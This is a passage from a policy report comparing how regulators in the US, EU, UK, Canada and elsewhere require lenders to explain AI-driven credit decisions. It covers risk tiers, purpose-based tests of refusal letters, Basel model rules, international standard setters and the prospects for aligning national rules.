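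### Sorting by risk

In *Navigating the Neural Network* (2024), Hammer, of the Wharton School, proposes that US regulators match explainability requirements to the harm an AI system could do. High-risk uses include financial advice, home loan decisions, insurance underwriting for individuals, and hiring. Customer service chatbots are medium-risk because they handle sensitive information, while calendar management and the production of marketing materials are low-risk. Hammer offers the classification as a starting point. She concedes that biased marketing could harm disadvantaged people much as biased credit scoring does, by keeping useful products from them.

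A risk ranking helps a supervisor decide where to spend its time, but it doesn't determine what each person should be told. Hammer treats both home loan decisions and money laundering detection as high-risk. A US lender must tell a refused mortgage applicant why it refused her, while a bank may commit a crime if it tells a customer that it has reported her for suspected money laundering. The two approaches could work together if the purpose of an explanation determined its content and the risk determined how strictly supervisors tested it.

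Hammer also lists the drawbacks of compulsory explanations: higher costs, a shift to simpler but less effective models, exposed trade secrets, and manipulation. In her example, an investor learns how a trading platform's model screens new clients and alters her profile to be accepted. Advice to loan applicants carries the same danger. An applicant who pays off card debt raises her score and becomes a safer borrower, but moving the debt to an account that the bureau can't see would improve only her score. Lenders should therefore recommend changes that reduce the risk of default as well as raise the score.

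### The Canadian factors

The Canadian forum, FIFAI, came closer to judging explanations by intent. Its first report, *A Canadian Perspective on Responsible AI* (2023), summarises workshops that OSFI and the Global Risk Institute organised. All participants agreed that the right level of explainability depends on what needs explaining, who needs the explanation, how much is at stake and how complex the model is. According to the report, an explanation may need to include whether AI made the decision or only assisted, and some models may be too complex to explain and so unsuitable for certain uses.

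The participants agreed on the factors but not on how to apply them. According to FIFAI, many would accept a black-box model if controls kept it within set limits, while some preferred using interpretable models and investing in better data. The four factors can't resolve this dispute because they set out what a bank should consider but not what its explanation must achieve. The report records the participants' views and is not official guidance.

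OSFI later included some of this thinking in the final version of its *Guideline E-23*, which expects banks and insurers to set explainability requirements. These may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, regulation, and the possible effect on customers. But a model's purpose is different from the purpose of an explanation. A credit model mainly helps decide whom to lend to, while its explanations serve several purposes. Each institution also writes its own requirements.

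FIFAI's second report, published in 2026, deals more directly with customers. It recommends that firms explain important AI-driven decisions "to the extent technically feasible" and give customers a clear route to redress. South Korea's AI Basic Act contains a similar qualification. Such qualifications create a poor incentive, because a lender that chooses a more opaque model can then give customers a worse explanation. Under the five-purpose scheme, a lender that couldn't pass the tests for customers would have to change its model or its process. Similarly, under the CFPB's withdrawn circular, a lender could not use ignorance of its own model as a defence.

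### Definitions, feasibility and form

Nannini and colleagues argue that any explanation standard should define its terms and identify who the explanation is for. They found that policies often refer to "end-users" without clarifying whether these are people who use the AI system or people who use the explanation. They also warn against requiring what no method can deliver. Much research, for example, concentrates on deep learning, although many organisations still rely on traditional models. Finally, people must be able to use the explanation, but they may lack the training or accept whatever confirms their beliefs.

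The five-purpose scheme identifies who receives explanations and tests whether they can use them, but it is weaker on feasibility. Even with the most effective explanation in the FCA's trial, many participants did not realise that the algorithm had ignored relevant facts. Legislators may therefore have to require disclosure of unused data before anyone knows how to present it well.

Górski also sees explanation as a way to give customers knowledge they can act on, but he would require it to take the form of a justification, like a judge's written reasons. This helps an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, but it may be less useful to one who wants to reapply, because a firm can justify a refusal well without saying what would have changed the outcome.

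He suggests that language models could draft such justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. Lenders could then produce justifications cheaply, which would give supervisors more reason to test them against the credit model's behaviour.

### Would firms know what the law required?

A rule that tells a lender to list up to four reasons is easy to follow. If the rule instead tells the lender to help people reapply successfully, the lender has to guess how much help is enough and may learn the answer only in court. Bordt and colleagues want a more explicit debate about the purposes of explanation duties, and they also urge EU legislators to write more specific provisions for legal certainty. Firms want detail too. When OSFI consulted on its guideline, respondents asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI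 added some throughout the final text.

But a list of required contents can also leave people uncertain, as CK's long dispute over the GDPR's list showed. Górski quotes European guidelines that break the GDPR's duty down further into the categories of data, their relevance, how the firm builds a profile, and how it uses the profile in the decision. A firm could supply every item and still not help an applicant spot a debt wrongly attributed to her.

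Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing sample letters that have passed the tests and treating lenders that use them properly as compliant. The commentary on Regulation B already does something similar for methods of selecting reasons. Sample letters would help small lenders most, because they can't afford to run trials.

The standard would still need a pass mark. If a regulator required 80% of readers to spot both wrong data and ignored facts, every explanation in the FCA's trial would fail. The threshold would have to depend on the type of error, and the first thresholds would be partly guesswork. A fixed list of required contents avoids this drawback, but only because it doesn't test whether anyone understood the letter.

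### Who chooses the purpose?

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. Developers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation, while a lender that expects a complaint would prefer an explanation that is hard to dispute. If lenders could choose the purpose of their explanations, they would tend to choose the one that exposed them least. For example, a lender might say that its letters exist to help people reapply, and then leave out the data that could reveal its mistakes.

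Legislators can prevent this by deciding which purposes an explanation must serve for each recipient. The lender could still choose among explanations that serve the same purpose. With a common black-box model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German Credit data. A lender that penalised people for where they shop could therefore truthfully tell some of them that a higher income would have got them the loan.

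The law could require lenders to disclose every factor that had more than a minor effect. It could also let applicants try out changes for themselves, as Freiesleben and colleagues propose, although an applicant can't experiment with a factor she doesn't know about. Both measures would reduce the lender's discretion without eliminating it.

A firm that works in several countries can also justify its explanations by citing whichever country's standard suits it. Nannini and colleagues warn about this kind of shopping between standards. It would be harder if countries shared a list of purposes, even if their laws otherwise differed.

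### Could supervisors enforce it?

Bordt and colleagues argue that a firm's explanations are useless to an examiner who can test its model on invented applicants. This is a good reason to accept direct tests as evidence about discrimination and soundness. Applicants still need explanations because they can't run such tests, but an examiner can use the same access to the model to check the explanations in the letters they receive.

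For example, she could take 200 refusal letters, enter the changes each one recommends into the model, and count how many applicants it would then approve. If it still rejected 40, one letter in five would have given useless advice. She wouldn't have to decide whether SHAP or LIME describes the model more accurately.

A dishonest lender might give the examiner a better-behaved model than the one it uses on customers. To guard against this, she could rerun some past applications and compare the results with the scores on file. Bordt and colleagues also caution that researchers don't yet know how much an examiner can establish by querying a model. With access to the source code and training data, she could run more powerful tests if she had the time and skill.

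Staffing may be the largest obstacle. FIFAI reports that Canadian regulators, like smaller firms, struggle to compete for AI specialists, who can earn far more at technology companies. A supervisor without them would probably go back to checking whether the paperwork is complete. It could instead start with the tests that need the least expertise, such as checking whether the advice in a letter works.

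### Explanations that people are owed anyway

People may have a right to an explanation even if it has no practical use to them. Bordt and colleagues mention the argument that opaque decisions by public authorities undermine human dignity, partly because citizens, unlike customers, can't go elsewhere. But a borrower has little more choice if every lender refuses her because of the same bureau's score. Quebec's law recognises something like this right, since a person can ask for the reasons behind an automated decision without saying how she will use them.

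If lenders had to explain decisions only when the explanation was useful, they could avoid explaining many of them. A lender that refused a 55-year-old because of his age could argue that he didn't need to know the reason, since he can't change his age. It could also justify withholding its rules by citing the FCA's trial, in which people who saw the exact rule behind a decision became worse at spotting mistakes.

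An intent-based standard should therefore determine only whether an explanation is good enough, while the law determines who is entitled to one. A lender can use the trial's average results to choose what to put at the top of its letter, but those averages don't justify withholding the rule from a customer who has a right to it and asks to see it.

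## Who could bring the rules into line, and by what route?

No international body can order a lender to explain a decision in a particular way. Supervisors, standards committees, governments and firms could each bring national explanation requirements closer together, but they control different parts of the rules and disagree about how much alignment is worthwhile.

### The industry's case for coherence

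The International Regulatory Strategy Group (IRSG), which represents the UK-based financial industry, argued for alignment in *AI in financial services: emerging global norms* (January 2026). It argues that coherent rules reduce compliance costs and encourage cross-border business, and that customers benefit through lower costs and more innovation. It doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

The IRSG complains that the EU AI Act can apply to an American bank that uses AI to lend to EU residents. Firms find it impractical to run different versions of a system in different countries, so they apply the Act across the whole business. The IRSG therefore wants governments to avoid rules that reach beyond their borders.

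But it doesn't want a global rulebook for AI. It expects detailed rules to go out of date quickly, and doubts that AI-specific regulation is necessary, because credit rules already cover AI systems that make lending decisions. It would prefer countries to move towards "broadly similar outcomes", with shared definitions and regulators who exchange experience.

That doubt undermines some of the IRSG's own advice. If these duties belong in credit law, countries would have to align their credit and data protection laws, which legislatures write. But the IRSG addresses many of its recommendations to international standard setters. Its comparison of nine jurisdictions has a related weakness. The IRSG calls the United States "innovation-first" and the EU "prescriptive", which fairly describes their AI policies. But a US lender must give or offer reasons for every consumer refusal, while an EU lender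 usually has to explain only if the customer asks.

The OECD's AI principles, which include transparency and explainability, have 47 adherents. The IRSG reports that most national AI strategies draw on them for growth, fairness and privacy, but that countries rely on their own guidance for transparency.

### The case for keeping some differences

Countries can learn from each other's rules only if the rules differ. Under the UK's draft guidance, lenders explain an automated refusal without being asked, while in Quebec the applicant has to ask for the reasons. In a few years, researchers could compare how many applicants in each place found and corrected a mistake, which a uniform rule would make impossible. But someone would have to collect the results, and trials like the FCA's are rare.

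Negotiators may also agree on a rule that combines the weaker parts of the American and European duties. The American duty, which grew out of anti-discrimination law, covers every refusal but requires only a short list of reasons. The European duties, which grew mostly out of data protection law, entitle people to a fuller explanation and often a human review, but usually only on request. The combined rule could require only a short list of reasons, given on request, with no human review.

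A common minimum reduces this danger because each country can still require more. That advantage disappears when the rules also set a maximum, as the EU's Consumer Credit Directive largely does.

The different origins also make it harder to agree on what explanations are for. Now that the CFPB has removed the effects test from Regulation B, American negotiators would probably resist an international text that required explanations to help test for disparities between groups. They might more readily agree that explanations should help applicants spot errors or learn how to qualify, since American and European law already serve these purposes to some extent.

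### Four routes compared

| Route | Who decides | What binds | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principles from global standard setters | Financial authorities, usually by consensus | Nothing, until a country adopts them in its own rules | Non-binding texts on AI from three bodies; apparently no AI standard from the Basel Committee |
| Technical standards | National standards bodies and their experts | Nothing, unless a law or contract gives the standard force | An international specification on explainability exists; delays to European standards helped postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules |
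| Equivalence | The country that recognises the other's rules | That country's decision, which it can usually withdraw | Apparently no decision on reasons for refusing consumer credit |
| Shared template | Firms and their associations | Contracts at most | Apparently none in general use across borders |

### What the standard setters have agreed

On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board published the final version of its 12 voluntary practices for adopting AI. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), one of them is for firms to understand how their systems produce outcomes, favour explainable models where appropriate, and add controls where transparency is limited.

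In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board came close to judging explanations by their purpose. It called explainability "not an end in itself" and valued it for making firms accountable, letting them check a model's soundness and helping them comply with the law. But it proposed no test of whether an explanation serves these purposes. It said a firm should consider a more explainable alternative, even one that performs worse, if extra controls can't bring an opaque model's risk within the firm's own risk appetite. Two banks with different risk appetites could therefore follow this practice and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

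The draft offers customers less. A firm may tell them that AI might materially influence a decision, and may inform them of their rights to an explanation or redress "if applicable". National law determines whether customers have these rights, and a firm that adopts the practices must still obey that law.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of securities supervisors, published a toolkit on AI in capital markets in May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes the tools as non-binding and usable under different regulatory models, and A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026) adds that they complement rather than replace national frameworks. Mondo Visione reports that IOSCO's board approved publication, so securities supervisors could agree on the text without waiting for any parliament. IOSCO will next review how firms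 handle governance, disclosure and record-keeping for AI, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

The insurance supervisors' 2025 paper likewise creates no new standards. The Basel Committee has been working on other subjects, and the main items from its May 2026 meeting were technology risk, cryptoassets and liquidity (Basel Committee, 2026). Its June report on technology risk describes how banks in different countries deal with non-malicious incidents. When it announced the report, the Committee said only that it would continue to monitor the digitalisation of finance.

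Voluntary texts can still influence supervision. In the law firm Skadden's analysis, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, Freas, Werry and Simon (2026) expect the draft practices to affect supervision and advise firms to compare their governance with them. If examiners in several countries start from the same list of practices, banks will have a reason to prepare the same answers for all of them.

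The bodies could also agree on vocabulary. Crisanto and colleagues recommend that public authorities and private firms work together on an international lexicon for AI, because countries still use different definitions, though many are moving towards the OECD's. A common definition would help most with laws such as the AI Act, whose duties depend on how AI is defined. It would make no difference to loan applicants in the US or India, who have a right to reasons whatever technology the lender uses.

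### A common text and different results: the Basel rules

The Basel rules on internal models show how much can still vary after countries agree on a detailed text. The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force, but its members commit to putting them into national law, and it reviews whether they have done so. The 2004 agreement, Basel II, introduced internal models for credit risk.

Countries first had to decide what counted as a default. Under the common text, a borrower is normally in default when 90 days behind, but a supervisor could extend this to as much as 180 days for retail loans. For credit cards, the EU uses 90 days and the United States 180.

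Suppose a European and an American bank each have 50,000 card customers who behave identically. In one year, 1,000 customers of each bank fall 90 days behind, and 400 of them catch up before day 180. The European bank records 1,000 defaults (2%) and the American bank records 600 (1.2%). The difference in capital would be smaller than these rates suggest, because customers who catch up cost the bank little and so reduce its average loss per default. But a supervisor who compared the two rates without knowing that the banks define default differently would conclude that the European bank had riskier customers.

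The two sides also applied the rules to different banks. The EU let any qualifying bank choose between a simpler and an advanced version of the approach. The United States required its largest and most international banks to use the advanced version and didn't offer the simpler one. In 2010, Congress made the standard formula a minimum for those banks, which removed much of the reward for building a better model.

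The wording closest to an explainability test also changed. The Basel text requires a bank's criteria for rating borrowers to be "plausible and intuitive". The EU's binding version applies those words to the bank's estimates too. The corresponding American rule requires estimates to be accurate, timely and reliable, and a model could meet that standard without anyone finding its results intuitive.

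Even banks that followed similar rules produced different numbers. In 2013 the committee published the results of an exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. The differences would have moved a capital ratio of 10% by less than one percentage point in either direction for most banks, but by as much as two points for some outliers.

The Basel Committee can criticise a country but can't fine it. In 2014 its reviewers graded the American rules "largely compliant" and the EU's "materially non-compliant", partly because EU law let banks that use internal models exclude most government bonds from those models. The EU has kept that exemption. The committee revised its standards in 2017 and set a common starting date of January 2022, which it later postponed by a year. The EU started in 2025, and the UK scheduled its version for January 2027. US regulators proposed in 2023 to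 end the use of internal models for credit risk capital, then began redrafting the proposal after banks objected.

Countries would probably diverge more on explanations, because they have no number like the 90-day limit to start from. The Basel text was still useful because supervisors can trace different results for the same borrowers to a definition or a method. A common text on explanation could be useful in the same way if its terms were precise, even if countries continued to impose different duties.

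### Technical standards

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, jointly write international technical standards. Besides their specification on explainability, they publish ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified under this standard, a bank must show that it has suitable procedures, but not that an applicant could understand its refusal letter.

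The European standards for the AI Act will have more force. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, are writing them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a high-risk system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers.

This presumption covers how the system works and what its provider tells the deployer, but not the explanation the deployer owes the affected person under Article 86. The standards could therefore settle what a software vendor tells a bank, but the bank would still have to work out what to tell its customer.

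They could also influence practice outside Europe. A vendor that prepares documentation for European banks may well give the same file to Canadian ones, since writing a second version costs money. The IRSG complains about a similar effect, but this one would be more welcome to a bank that has struggled to get information from its vendor.

A technical committee is well placed to define how closely an explanation must match a model, but less suited to deciding whether a refused applicant should receive an explanation, because that is a political question.

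### Recognising another country's rules

Under equivalence, a country lets foreign firms satisfy its rules by following those of their home country. The EU does this in several areas of wholesale finance, such as clearing houses. The European Commission generally makes the decision alone and can withdraw it, so firms can lose equivalence for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In 2019, for example, the Commission let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a wider treaty.

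Equivalence works poorly for explanations to customers. If Germany accepted the American notice, a refused applicant would lose the right to a human review and the explanation of how her data affected the decision. Germany would give up part of its own citizens' protection, and EU law leaves it little freedom to do so.

The UK's and the EU's rules are closer. In December 2025 the Commission renewed its finding that British law protects personal data adequately, after the UK had relaxed its limits on automated decisions. That finding lets firms send personal data from the EU to the UK, but a British bank must still comply with the GDPR when it lends to people in Germany.

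Governments have been more willing to recognise each other's rules for professional clients. A financial services agreement between the UK and Switzerland, in force since January 2026, covers mainly wholesale business and wealthy customers. Supervisors could perhaps start by accepting each other's model validation. If a bank uses the same credit model in Britain and Canada, the Canadian supervisor could accept the British tests of the model's design and check only how well it predicts for Canadian borrowers.

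### A template that firms adopt

Firms can standardise documents without waiting for governments. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, publishes a questionnaire that banks use to check each other's controls against money laundering. Banks have a reason to use it because they can give the same answers to many partners.

A credit bureau or software vendor could use a similar form to give a lender the data used, the main factors in the score, and the effect of changing each factor. The lender could then explain a low score to the customer, which European lenders often can't do now.

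Banks have less reason to agree on a generous letter to customers. A lender that adopted the four-jurisdiction letter described earlier would have to offer Americans human reviews, while its competitors could continue to send the short notice. Drafting is a smaller obstacle, since only two passages of that letter needed separate wording. It would help if supervisors promised to treat lenders that use the letter as compliant.

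### American and European politics in 2026

The current US administration prefers non-binding guidance for banks and has had considerable influence over the international work. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the Financial Stability Board committee responsible for the practices (GFMA, 2026). Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of Singapore's central bank, led the work on AI.

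According to Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, the Financial Stability Board delivered its sound practices for responsible AI adoption to the G20 group of large economies at the request of the American presidency. Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* quotes an official who called the planned final report a "US G20 deliverable". The set of reports delivered to the G20 also included draft principles for making regulation more efficient and more focused on risk.

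The Federal Reserve is unlikely to support binding international guidance on models, since in April it replaced its own guidance with a text it doesn't enforce. Bowman's speeches also suggest this. In July she said that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly and that she was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026). A week later she argued that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell, *Fed's Bowman*, 2026).

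The EU has also been relaxing its rules, but more selectively. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties but did not delay the Consumer Credit Directive, and its governments seem to want to keep Article 22 of the GDPR as it is. The EU and the US are therefore moving closer on the burden they place on banks and their models, but not on what they require banks to tell customers.

American and EU financial regulators meet regularly in a joint forum, which can't change either side's laws. The G20 will probably remain the more active channel. Basar reports that safe adoption of AI will stay on the Financial Stability Board's agenda next year, when the UK is due to hold the G20 presidency. Refusal letters may not get much attention there. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Board, warned about the risks of the most advanced AI models in his August letter to G20 ministers and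 described markets as vulnerable to a disorderly fall (Bailey, 2026).

### Supervisory practice is nearer than customers' rights

Supervisors are much closer to agreeing on how to examine banks' models than countries are to agreeing on customers' rights. They already sit on the same committees, and they can usually revise their guidance without new legislation. The texts of 2025 and 2026 also share many ideas, such as requiring more explanation for more important decisions. But the agreement is still limited, and the Financial Stability Board's practices, for example, cover generative AI, while the American model guidance excludes it.

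Customers' rights depend on legislatures and courts. Bowman can't negotiate away the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and European supervisors can't change how the CJEU reads the GDPR. The most relevant treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States, the UK and the EU signed in September 2024. Its parties must ensure that people have enough information to contest decisions that significantly affect their human rights. But a signature alone doesn't make these duties binding, and each party has considerable freedom in how it applies them to private companies such as banks.

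Shared supervisory tools could help customers sooner. In Project Noor, the Bank for International Settlements is working with the FCA and the authorities of Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia on a prototype that would let supervisors check banks' models for themselves. According to the Financial Stability Board's draft, the prototype would show which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision is to changes in them. The FCA and Singapore's central bank have also agreed to test AI systems together.

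With such a tool, an examiner could check the reasons in refusal letters against the model. Examiners in London and Hong Kong could run the same check even though British and Hong Kong law give applicants different rights. They would still depend on national law for access to the banks' models and the authority to act on what they found.
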